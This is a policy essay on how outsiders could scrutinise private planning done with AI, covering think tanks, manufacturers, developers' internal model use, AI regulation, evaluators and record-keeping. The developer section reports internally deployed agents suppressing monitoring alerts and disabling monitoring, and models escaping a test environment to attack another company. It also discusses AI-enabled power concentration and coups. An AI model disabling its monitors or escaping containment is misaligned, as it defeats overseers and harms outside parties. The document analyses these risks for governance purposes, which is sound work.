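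One can reasonably defend leaving this work largely unregulated. Open publication lets anyone criticise it, and independence protects people whose employers would prefer them to keep quiet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, had written a well-regarded forecast of AI progress before OpenAI hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the company limited what he could speculate about in public, and the sequel he had promised appeared only after he left. A rule requiring forecasters to get an institution's approval might have prevented the sequel from being published.

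Publication has also let outside critics check the work. Reporters questioned TBI's use of ChatGPT within days, and Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes how the bank took down a report after the site asked about its sources. South Africa's AI policy was still a draft when journalists found the false citations, so the government could withdraw it before it took effect.

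Outside criticism is a much weaker defence against errors in unpublished advice. The Chinese Think Tank Index has recorded more than 30,000 internal policy briefs, about a third of the nearly 90,000 publications and briefs in its three main categories. Outside critics can't correct an invented source in a brief they never see. Independence doesn't help either, since a confidential memo adds no dissenting voice to public debate. Confidentiality can still be useful, because it lets an adviser tell a minister that a favourite policy will fail.

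Private advice is common in Britain too, and some of it comes from people who move between government and think tanks. Laura Gilbert told a UK parliamentary committee that she had left the prime minister's office to run an AI programme for TBI and the Ellison Institute of Technology, which was still advising the technology department one day a week. Nothing suggests that this advice was poor or that AI produced it. The public knows about the arrangement because she described it, but anyone who wanted to read the advice would usually have to request it from the department, which could refuse under an exemption.

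In the energy-tax example, critics might refute the published report while the memo remained in the minister's folder. If the think tank had never published the report, the official who received the memo might be the only outsider who could ask where the figure of 40,000 jobs came from.

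## What changes when the company planning with AI also builds it?

Unlike the manufacturer and the think tank, which plan with models that anyone can buy, a company that develops AI can plan with a model nobody else has, train it for its own purposes and keep the results to itself. Developers have published figures on how much coding and research their models do, but very little about AI's role in their corporate strategy. The new laws and pledges that cover this internal use deal mainly with catastrophic risk, so a developer could follow all of them without telling anyone how AI shaped its business plans.

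### What developers have that their customers don't

Suppose a leading AI developer is thinking of selling planning software to factories. It can ask an unreleased model which existing software vendors are weakest and what price would win over their customers. Those vendors can only consult models already on sale.

A company planning with AI it built is a case of internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, observed that developers already used models internally months before releasing them. Delaying a release for safety reasons, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, can lengthen this period of internal use if the company keeps using the model itself.

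The internal version may also have fewer restrictions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research and development. Some employees can rewrite a model's instructions or connect it to confidential data and other AI systems. A helpful-only model would probably draft a misleading letter to a regulator if asked, which a supplier's chatbot might refuse to do.

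Developers can also shape the advice through training. Our developer could train a model on its own past deals and their results. This might make the advice more useful, or it might teach the model to repeat the company's mistakes. The developer also has some influence over the advice its competitors get. If it starts competing with a supplier, and the supplier asks the developer's public chatbot how to respond, the developer has an interest in the answer. There is no public evidence that any developer has biased strategic advice to favor itself. Forethought wrote in 2025 that hiding this kind of loyalty to a developer in a prominent model would be very difficult, but expected it to become easier as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

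Developers also learn early what the next models will be able to do, which would help anyone deciding whom to hire or what to build. When Anthropic launched a research institute in March 2026, it said the institute had access to information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. The institute plans to share what it learns with the public, but Anthropic decides what to share and when.

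The manufacturer's use of AI is private too, but outsiders can buy access to the same model and test how it answers. They can't do that with a model its developer uses only internally.

### Plenty about coding, little about strategy

Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the share at more than 80% for May, but it counted code merged into the company's software, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures.

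OpenAI's goal was to have an automated research intern by September 2026. That month, it announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had one, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

In October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to a lawsuit described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents can do that while writing code, a company has good reason to doubt its logs of their work on a plan.

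The evidence on strategy is much thinner. Stix and colleagues cite a podcast in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said, "I think with AI and work with my colleagues." That could describe anything from preparing for a meeting to choosing an acquisition. Kwon and Casper include strategic planning among the scarce skills that developers have strong incentives to automate, but they give no example of a developer doing so. Executives who sell AI for office work very likely plan with it at least sometimes, but the public probably knows more about how Krafton's chief executive used ChatGPT than about how OpenAI's executives use it.

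### How exclusive advice could concentrate power

Stix and colleagues and Forethought both argue that internal AI could give a small group far too much power. Applied to strategic advice, their argument needs roughly five premises:

- AI becomes better at strategy than the best human experts.
- One developer, or a few of them, gains a large lead and keeps it long enough to use it.
- Only a few people in the company can use the full system, and outsiders don't know how good it is.
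- The company can turn better advice into money or influence.
- Competitors, regulators, courts and employees don't stop it in time.

The first premise is conjecture. Forethought says its argument depends on AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, but in the CEO-Bench simulation no run by an AI model earned as much as a simple program with fixed rules.

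To support the second premise, Forethought cites the rising cost of training, the possibility that a government will merge competing projects, and AI's growing role in AI research. Stix and colleagues illustrate the last of these by starting from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. If AI raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, a company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9<sup>0.5</sup> = 3.

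Release delays would also matter more at the faster pace. If a developer always released its models six months late, its internal algorithms would be about 1.7 times as efficient as the public's at the normal pace (3<sup>0.5</sup>) and three times as efficient at the faster one. The ninefold gain is only an assumption, and a more efficient algorithm doesn't necessarily give better advice about a merger.

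Forethought's main reason for the third premise is that executives could cite security to keep the best system to themselves. Today many researchers need access to a new model to do their jobs. If AI replaced them, fewer people would know what the model could do.

The last two premises are easier to meet for commercial power than for political power. Our developer would only need to win customers faster than other suppliers could respond. Stix and colleagues imagine a company with an AI workforce outcompeting human-run businesses in almost any industry it enters. They also suggest that governments might come to rely on such a company's advice, so that decisions gradually move away from elected institutions without anyone breaking the law.

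Forethought is concerned with the illegal seizure of a state. It argues that exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters with political strategy, propaganda and finding weaknesses in a constitution. But several of the routes to a coup it considers also require hacking or autonomous weapons, so better advice alone probably wouldn't be enough.

### Rivals, execution and staff

Competitors may catch up before a lead is worth much. In RehearsalBench, the best model's plans beat the seventh-best model's by less than 2% of costs. The gap could be larger in a contest where the winner takes the whole market. Even a short lead could have lasting effects if the company used it to buy a rival or sign customers to ten-year contracts.

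A company still has to carry out good advice. A plan to dominate factory software needs engineers, salespeople and customers who trust the product, and the other suppliers will react. Courts can also undo a plan, as happened to Krafton after it followed much of the plan ChatGPT gave it. Stix and colleagues would reply that AI could do much of the work as well as the planning. That is most plausible for a software business, where developers already use AI for most of their coding, and least plausible for a company that has to build plants or win permits.

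The third objection is that employees can refuse to carry out a harmful plan or tell someone about it. Forethought agrees that this has historically been an important check on power, but worries that AI could replace the people who might refuse. Employees may also be afraid to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

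California protects employees who report catastrophic risks from AI only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. A strategy employee might not qualify, and if the plan were aggressive but legal, there might be no violation to report.

These objections make a sudden takeover by one company look unlikely with present systems. They apply less to the possibility of a gradual commercial advantage, because a company doesn't need a permanent lead or a disloyal act by its staff to benefit from better advice every quarter.

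### Which rules reach internal use

| Rule or pledge | Does it reach internal use? | Does it cover strategic use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for catastrophic risk | Only if the use creates such a risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in nearly the same terms | Only if the use creates such a risk |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, if the company puts the model to work in the EU | Rarely, though the code mentions concentration of power |
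| White House accord | Yes, but voluntarily | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes, for agreed subjects | Not in the first phase |

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain publicly how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. They must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define "extensively". A board that consults an unreleased model on only two decisions a year might fall below the threshold, even if both are major. The state also doesn't receive the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify the summaries.

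The definition of catastrophic risk excludes most strategy. It requires a model to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also have one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from control. Our developer could put every competing supplier out of business through lawful competition, costing their owners several billion dollars, and have nothing to include in its summary.

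New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April. In the version that Kwon and Casper analysed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also requires large developers to register, and to renew their registration every two years. New York learns from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run internally or what they ask the models.

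The European rules reach internal use less directly. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. Under a recital, which helps courts interpret the Act, a developer should be treated as having placed a model on the market once it builds the model into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the duties would therefore cover most general-purpose models that developers use in their own operations, though this reading remains untested. The Act's research exemption wouldn't cover a model used to plan a product launch.

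Developers can meet these duties by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to manage the risks of their most powerful models throughout each model's life, including before release. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also mentions concentration of power among the wider risks developers should consider, which is the closest any of these rules comes to the argument above. But each developer decides whether its own business planning poses such a risk, and if the model stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety process.

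General law can apply to a company's internal use of AI when that use harms outsiders. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July incident in which AI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. The case could establish that a developer is responsible for what its models do before release. Such a ruling wouldn't help a supplier that lost its customers to a competitor with good advice, unless the competitor's conduct was unlawful, unfair or deceptive.

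### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a voluntary, single-page document. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for overseeing the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set a common testing method or name a common auditor.

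The controls concern how models behave, especially in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. If our developer's model gave excellent advice on driving out competitors and did no hacking, all four layers of control could work perfectly without anyone examining the plan. The board committee would be the natural body to ask how executives use unreleased models for strategy, but this isn't part of the accord.

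Embedded evaluators could see more because they work inside the company. In September Amodei promised them access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same pledge. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

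OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. None of them is assigned to check whether executives use these models to decide which companies to buy or which markets to enter.

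Their access is also narrower than an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but says that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Access to internal messages matters particularly for strategy, as in the Krafton case, where executives' messages to each other showed how ChatGPT had influenced the company.

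Another limit is on what evaluators can publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October both companies were seeking strict control over this, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says that it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Business plans are among a company's most confidential information, so an evaluator who came across one would probably have to leave it out.

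Some of the 2025 proposals would cover strategic use better. Stix and colleagues want each developer to set rules on who may use its most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, with a dedicated board to oversee them. Forethought wants developers to disclose how they use their computing power and to share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups. Sharing would directly weaken the developer's exclusive advantage. Sharing a model's skill at business advice would also be safer than sharing its skill at hacking, although a model that is good at one may be good at the other. Even if it had to share, our developer could give the suppliers access to its newest model and keep for itself the version trained on its own deals.

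## Which private plans should outsiders be able to examine, and what records would they need?

Outsiders have a good claim to examine a private plan if it could seriously harm people who have no say in it, or if the public or the government relies on it. Most plans meet neither condition. When a plan does meet one, a confidential review by one person is often enough, as long as the company has kept a useful record.

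### Why outsiders might need to see a plan

The manufacturer's workers have no say over the directors, who answer to shareholders. The directors therefore have good reason to check whether closing the plant will save money, but less reason to check whether a buyer could keep it running.

A think tank's estimate can affect even more people if it ends up in a tax bill. Legislators can question officials about their figures, and it makes little sense for the public to lose that protection because the person who asked the chatbot for a figure works outside government.

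Outside review might also catch correlated error, which a company can't find in its own files. Suppose the twelve manufacturers all ask the same model whether to close a plant, and each forecast assumes that the other eleven will keep producing. Each plan looks sensible alone, and only someone who read several would notice that the assumption fails if all the firms close plants. Nobody has documented such a case, so this is a weaker reason than the first two.

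Scrutiny matters more for decisions that are hard to undo, such as closing a plant, than for those a company can reverse within a week, such as a price cut. Once the company has sold the machines and the workers have moved away, it can't easily reopen the plant, and finding the mistake can only help with later decisions about other plants.

### Why companies and researchers might object

Directors need to discuss unpleasant possibilities before they decide. If the chief executive expects the workers to read her questions about closure, she may not ask them until it is too late to save the plant. A leak could also do damage, because customers who hear a rumour of closure may take their orders elsewhere. Governments make a similar argument when they withhold internal deliberations from the public.

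Scrutiny could also expose trade secrets. A competitor who saw the manufacturer's order book would learn the manufacturer's customers and prices. The law generally protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so publishing the order book would end the protection, but showing it to someone under a confidentiality agreement normally wouldn't. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason not to publish a plan, but a much weaker reason to refuse a confidential review.

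For think tanks and independent researchers, free expression is the more serious objection. Researchers might hesitate to criticise a minister if officials could demand their drafts. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state's attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The case concerned freedom of association, but it suggests that a law making every American think tank file its prompts with the government would be hard to defend in court.

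Keeping records also takes time, and the burden is greatest for small organisations. A bank can hire someone to do it, while an independent researcher has to take the hours from her research.

Where harm is unlawful and the victim can prove it, companies can reasonably answer that they are already liable, for example for breaking a contract, misleading investors or injuring someone. But closing a plant because of a bad forecast is usually lawful, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the board little reason to worry about the workers' losses.

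In most cases, a company shouldn't face more scrutiny for using AI than for hiring a mediocre consultant. A plan to cut jobs has the same effect on workers either way, and a rule that applied only to AI might push companies towards worse advisers. Using AI matters more for which records a reviewer needs. A reviewer can ask a consultant why she rejected an option, but a model asked the same question months later may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its original answer, so the reviewer needs a record of the original exchange.

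### A proportionate test

These arguments suggest four factors for deciding whether outsiders should be able to examine a plan: how much it could affect them, whether the decision is reversible, how far the public relies on the plan, and how much of the decision the organisation has delegated to AI. No regulator is known to use this exact test, so claims about its effects rest on reasoning rather than evidence from use.

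Heavy use of AI doesn't justify outside scrutiny of a plan unless people outside the organisation stand to lose much from it. Existing laws can supply a threshold. The American WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before they close a site where 50 or more people would lose their jobs. A duty to allow review could also start at 50 job losses, a number outsiders could check. If each company judged for itself whether its plan was important, some would find reasons to exempt themselves.

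If a decision is hard to reverse, reviewers should examine it before it takes effect. For other decisions, an occasional check afterwards is usually enough. If the public relies heavily on a plan, that is a reason to publish the reasoning behind it, since one reviewer can't stand in for everyone who might use or dispute it. If an AI agent carries out decisions, the reviewer also needs to know what it did, what limits it had and who could stop it.

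The third plan in the table comes from an invented café chain that lets an AI agent choose its seasonal menu.

| | Closing the plant | Publishing the 40,000-jobs estimate | Choosing the café menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes for outsiders | High for the workers and the town | Potentially high for taxpayers, but spread thinly | Low, if the chain follows food-safety law |
| Reversibility | Very hard to reverse | Easy to correct the report, harder to repeal a tax cut | Easy to reverse within weeks |
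| Public reliance | Little | Heavy | None |
| Delegation | AI advises and the board decides | AI produces the main number and people write the report | AI chooses dishes and orders ingredients |
| Suitable scrutiny | Confidential review before the final vote, and a summary for the workers | Publication of the prompts and calculations | None from outside |

The café chain delegates the most and needs the least scrutiny. That would change if the agent started choosing which cafés to close.

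The think tank's private memo to the minister is harder to classify, because the public depends on it but can't read it. The department could require the think tank to send its prompts and calculations with the memo. Officials could then check the number, and the public could at least request the material under freedom-of-information law, though an exemption might apply.

### What to write down

Eight fields are enough for most planning records. The entries below are for the manufacturer's closure and are invented.

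| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the plant closure |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The product, date, settings and number of runs | GPT-6 Astra on the company's account, 12 January 2027, with web search; five runs |
| Question asked | The exact wording, including earlier attempts | First: "Write the case for closing the plant." Later: "How likely are orders to fall below break-even within three years? Compare closure, sale and retooling." |
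| Sources supplied | What the model received, and any important material it didn't | Order book, two years of accounts and emails from two customers; not the works manager's estimate for retooling |
| Outputs relied on | The forecasts and options that affected the decision, and options the planners dropped | A 70% chance of falling below break-even (the runs ranged from 55% to 80%); nobody costed a sale to the managers |
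| Checks made | Who checked what, what they found and what they left unchecked | A finance analyst found a lapsed contract in the order book and reran the forecast; nobody called the two customers |
| Dissent | Objections from people, and the best case against the plan | The works manager said that retooling would keep one customer; one director agreed |
| Human decision-maker | Who decided, when, and whether they could realistically have refused | The board, by seven votes to one, on 2 March; it had the paper for three weeks and could have asked for more work |
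| Later outcome | What happened, compared with the forecast, and when to check | Check in March 2028 and March 2030 how many parts the two customers bought from anyone |

The most useful entries are the embarrassing ones, which would show a reviewer that the chief executive first asked for a case for closure, that the model never received the retooling estimate, and that a phone call might have settled the biggest uncertainty. A record that said only "AI-assisted, human-reviewed" would omit all of this.

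The last field lets the company partly check its forecast even after the plant has closed, because it may be able to learn how many parts the two customers bought from other suppliers. If the customers kept buying the old part in large numbers, the forecast was probably wrong.

The company should save the model's answers as well as the model's name, because developers retire old versions and the same question can produce a different answer the next day. Even a complete record can't list an option that the model didn't suggest and the board didn't consider, though the list of sources may help a reviewer guess why they missed it.

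### Private records, confidential review and publication

The manufacturer would keep the full record and the saved chats. Managers could use them to learn from mistakes, and a court could demand them in a dispute, but nobody else would see them routinely.

A confidential reviewer would read the full record before the final vote and could ask for the chats behind it. The reviewer would tell the board, and perhaps the workers' representatives, whether the forecast rested on adequate evidence and what was missing, but wouldn't decide whether to close the plant.

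The public version could fit on a page that lists which model the company used and for what, the assumptions that mattered most, who checked them and who made the decision. It should include the assumptions because outsiders sometimes know things that a reviewer doesn't. If the workers read that the forecast assumes both customers will leave, a driver who delivers to one of them may be able to point out that it has just renewed its old production line. The company could describe that assumption without naming the customers or printing its prices.

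### How clients, publishers and funders can ask for records

Clients can put these duties into a contract, as the Australian government already does for some strategic advice. The terms are in the Department of Finance's *Schedule 6* (2025), an order form for consultancy work. If an agency allows AI, the consultancy must state which systems it will use, why, how extensively, with what government data and under what safeguards. It must check the outputs for accuracy, keep detailed records of the AI use and hand them over promptly if the agency asks. It remains fully responsible for the work. If the agency refuses consent, or the consultancy declares that it won't use AI, the contract forbids it.

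Most central government agencies must buy this kind of advice through one panel of approved suppliers, according to the Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026). They can spend part of their budget, generally up to 5%, with other firms, whose contracts won't automatically include the clause. The guide also warns that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive.

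The clause covers the first part of a planning record much better than the rest. It expressly requires records of the system, the scope of its use, the data it handled and any other systems it interacted with. An agency could argue that this data includes prompts and answers. But the clause doesn't mention dissent, rejected options or later outcomes. Under the order form, consultancies by default needn't deliver internal working papers that the law or professional standards require them to keep. An agency that wants the prompts would be wise to request them explicitly.

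The clause resembles optional model terms that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency published in March 2025. *The DTA’s Model AI Clauses*, a guide to those terms by the law firm Mallesons, warns that approving every use separately could delay a large project, and that suppliers may pass on the cost of keeping records. The guide also says that the duty to provide records applies only while the supplier is using AI for the work. That is a serious gap for strategy, because people may not suspect a mistake until years later. A client could close it by requiring the supplier to keep the record until after the last outcome check.

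Private clients can copy these terms. In *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* (2025), Dawson, Clarke and colleagues expected some to do so. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (HWL Ebsworth, 2026) includes a sample term in which the supplier promises that the work will contain no fabricated sources, however it was produced. Another stops subcontractors from using AI without the customer's express approval. The first would have let Deloitte's clients complain of a breach of contract without arguing over whether AI caused the errors.

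Publishers can provide some oversight even if they ask for less. A newspaper could refuse to print the 40,000-jobs figure until the think tank showed an editor how it got the number, then publish a short note on the method. The editor would act as the confidential reviewer, and the note as the public disclosure.

A funder could require the think tank to keep records for five years. The funder could also pay for the extra time this takes and appoint an expert to inspect a sample. Ideally, the funder would not read the drafts itself, since it might use that access to press for conclusions it likes.

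None of these routes applies to the manufacturer if it plans without a consultant. A lender could require a record as a condition of a loan, and a union could try to negotiate for one. Otherwise, outsiders would need a new law or the company's consent to get access.

### Does disclosing AI use lower trust?

In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people who disclosed their use of AI tended to be trusted less, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments, which Schilke and Reimann (2025) report in *The Transparency Dilemma*, covered roles such as supervisor, subordinate and professor, and tasks ranging from communications and analytics to art. The loss of trust was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it didn't disappear.

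Schilke and Reimann also found the penalty whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and it was larger when a third party exposed the AI use. Disclosure is therefore the better choice for someone who expects to get caught, but many private planners have no reason to expect that. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a consultant by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 30. If the chance of exposure is *p*, concealment lowers trust by 30*p* points on average, which is less than 10 whenever *p* is below one in three. These numbers are invented, but the experiments suggest that exposure reduces trust more than disclosure does, and the known failures suggest that AI use is unlikely to be exposed when the advice stays private.

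Lower trust isn't always a bad result. If a client trusted a forecast because she thought an expert had spent a month on it, and a chatbot produced it in a minute, she ought to reconsider. But a general suspicion of AI hurts careful users along with careless ones. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that nobody yet knows whether this loss of trust will shrink as AI becomes more common and reliable. A consultant with a long record of accurate forecasts might also lose less trust than a stranger in an experiment.

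Procurement rules can make it more tempting to hide the use of AI. The Department of Finance's *Professional Contracting Services* (2026), a form that Australian agencies use to request quotes for contractors, asks bidders to describe how they plan to use AI. It also suggests that agencies judge bids partly on risk, including the risks from that use. Agencies have good reason to consider those risks, but a bidder who fears losing marks may say it won't use AI.

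A mandatory rule can reduce this temptation even if it doesn't remove the trust penalty. When every bidder has to answer, an honest one no longer stands out for mentioning AI. A false answer also becomes a breach of contract, so getting caught has worse consequences. Agencies could also score bidders on how well they check their AI's work and give no credit for avoiding AI.

### Keeping people from switching to unlogged tools

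Requiring a company to keep every chat could leave it with worse records, because a director who fears that a lawyer will one day read her half-formed questions can ask them on her own phone. She has reason to worry, since ChatGPT's advice became evidence in the Krafton case even though the chief executive had deleted some logs.

It is not known how often retention rules push people to other tools, but people clearly have the opportunity to switch. On Think Tanks describes AI use at many think tanks as individual and often invisible to managers, who may not know which projects involve it or what data staff have entered.

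A narrower record-keeping duty would give people less reason to avoid it. The manufacturer could keep the outputs that influenced its plan and the prompts that produced them, and delete exploratory chats after, say, 90 days unless it expected a dispute. This would lose some evidence, including warnings that a manager read and ignored. The record should therefore list the main options and objections in the model's outputs, even if the board never discussed them.

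The approved tool also has to be good enough that staff want to use it. If the company's chatbot is two years out of date and a director has an excellent one on her phone, a written policy probably won't keep her on the company's system. If the approved tool saved the model version, prompts and answers automatically, staff would have much less to write down.

Finally, whoever presents the plan could sign a statement that the record covers every AI output they relied on, including those from personal accounts. This would not stop a determined liar, but someone who had not thought of a chat on her phone as part of the plan would have to decide whether to include it.

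## Who could check private planning, and what sanctions could they use?

No single body is well placed to see the whole of a private plan, judge it independently and penalise the planner in time to make a difference. A company's internal auditors can see the most, but they work for the company. A court is independent and can award damages, but it usually acts after the plan has been carried out, for example once a plant has closed. Private planning therefore needs a combination of checks. Even compulsory checks can fail, as New York City's attempt to make employers audit their hiring software shows.

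| Who acts | What they can see | How independent they are | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee with internal audit | Whatever the company has kept | Independent of managers at best, but not of the company | Delay or rejection of the plan; discipline |
| Ethics board | What managers show it | Moderately, if its members are outsiders | Usually only advice or a public resignation |
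| External auditor or certifier | What the contract allows | Moderately, because the company usually pays | A critical report; refusal of a certificate |
| Employee who reports wrongdoing | What the job reveals | Varies, and speaking up is risky | Nothing directly |
| Incident-reporting body | What people choose to report | Highly, if neither industry nor a regulator runs it | Usually nothing |
| Insurer | Application forms and past claims | Moderately, because it wants to sell the policy | Higher premiums, exclusions or refusal of cover |
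| Court | Relevant documents, once someone sues | Highly | Damages and orders |
| Funder or client | What the contract gives it | Poorly, if it likes the conclusion | Withheld payment; no further work |

### Checks inside the company

Internal auditors test whether an organisation's controls work. In a well-run listed company they report to a committee of directors who aren't managers. They should report to this committee rather than to the chief executive, who may be the planner, as at Krafton. Before the vote on closing the manufacturer's plant, they could compare the planning record with the saved chats, rerun the forecast and tell the committee what nobody had checked. They wouldn't need to decide whether the closure was wise.

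Many organisations leave oversight of AI to managers. Dotto (2026), in *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations*, asked governance professionals at companies, charities, public bodies and educational institutions who was responsible for it. Of the 73 who answered, 38 said management alone, 18 said a board committee and 17 said the full board. Forty-six had a procedure for a person to check AI-generated content. But Dotto also found that some organisations delete AI-generated records, sometimes within 72 hours, to limit what a court could later demand. An internal auditor who came after the deletion might find only the approved minutes.

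An ethics board can ask who a plan would harm, which internal auditors may not consider part of their job, but managers can ignore its advice. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones, although most of its AI ethics board had voted against even a small trial. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations had an effect partly because the drones were already public knowledge. A member who resigned over a confidential plant closure couldn't explain why without breaching confidentiality. A company could give its ethics board more influence by letting it delay a directors' vote for two weeks and add its objections to the paper the directors receive.

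Employees may know things that never reach a committee, but the law protects them only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. American law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors. British law protects workers who report problems such as crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety. An analyst who revealed that the manufacturer had lied to investors about its forecast would have a good claim to protection, but she probably wouldn't if she revealed only that the board was about to close a plant because of a bad forecast. The manufacturer could promise not to punish staff who tell the committee about hidden AI use or altered records, though a company policy is weaker than a statute.

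### Insurers, courts and incident reports

Many companies buy insurance that pays directors' legal costs and some damages. An insurer could charge less if the board kept planning records, but it has reason to care only about harms that lead to claims. Workers can rarely sue over a lawful closure, so their losses don't affect the premium. When the law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the American market for directors' insurance, they found that insurers did little to supervise the companies they covered. Some American insurers have drafted exclusions for AI-related claims, which might make directors more careful or just less open about using AI.

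Courts can impose much heavier sanctions, but only for unlawful conduct. In October 2026 New York City's consumer and worker protection department proposed a rule that companies can't escape liability under the city's consumer laws by blaming technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's article *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). The rule would prevent that defense, but it wouldn't make a poor strategy unlawful.

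Legislators could instead penalise a company for skipping a required step. A British employer must consult workers' representatives before it makes 20 or more people redundant at one site within 90 days. If it doesn't, a tribunal can award each affected worker up to 180 days' pay. For 300 workers who earn £100 per calendar day, the total could reach £5.4 million. The tribunal wouldn't have to decide whether the redundancies were a good idea. A law could set a similar penalty for hiding a planning record or avoiding a compulsory review.

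Incident reporting, by contrast, encourages people to admit mistakes. American pilots can report theirs confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. A similar body for planning could help with correlated error. If five of the twelve manufacturers reported that a model had failed to account for their competitors' closures, the body could warn the other seven. It would have to remove confidential details so that competitors couldn't use the reports to coordinate. The larger problem is that a board may never discover that it closed a viable plant, whereas a pilot usually knows when something has gone wrong.

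### What an ISO certificate covers

A company may point to a certificate as evidence that it uses AI responsibly. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for AI management systems. To meet the standard, an organisation must set up, maintain and keep improving the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which it controls its work with AI.

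An outside body can check whether the system meets the requirements and issue a certificate. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for these certifiers, which ISO (2025) says are meant to ensure that they are competent and rigorous. IEC (2025), the international electrical standards body that publishes both standards with ISO, classifies the certifiers' work as third-party conformity assessment.

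The certificate could give the manufacturer's workers some confidence that the company assesses AI risks and assigns responsibility for them. It wouldn't show that the demand forecast was accurate or that the board had considered selling the plant to its managers. A certifier examines samples of an organisation's work and might never open the closure file. Even if it did, it would check whether staff followed the procedures, and good procedures can still produce a bad plan.

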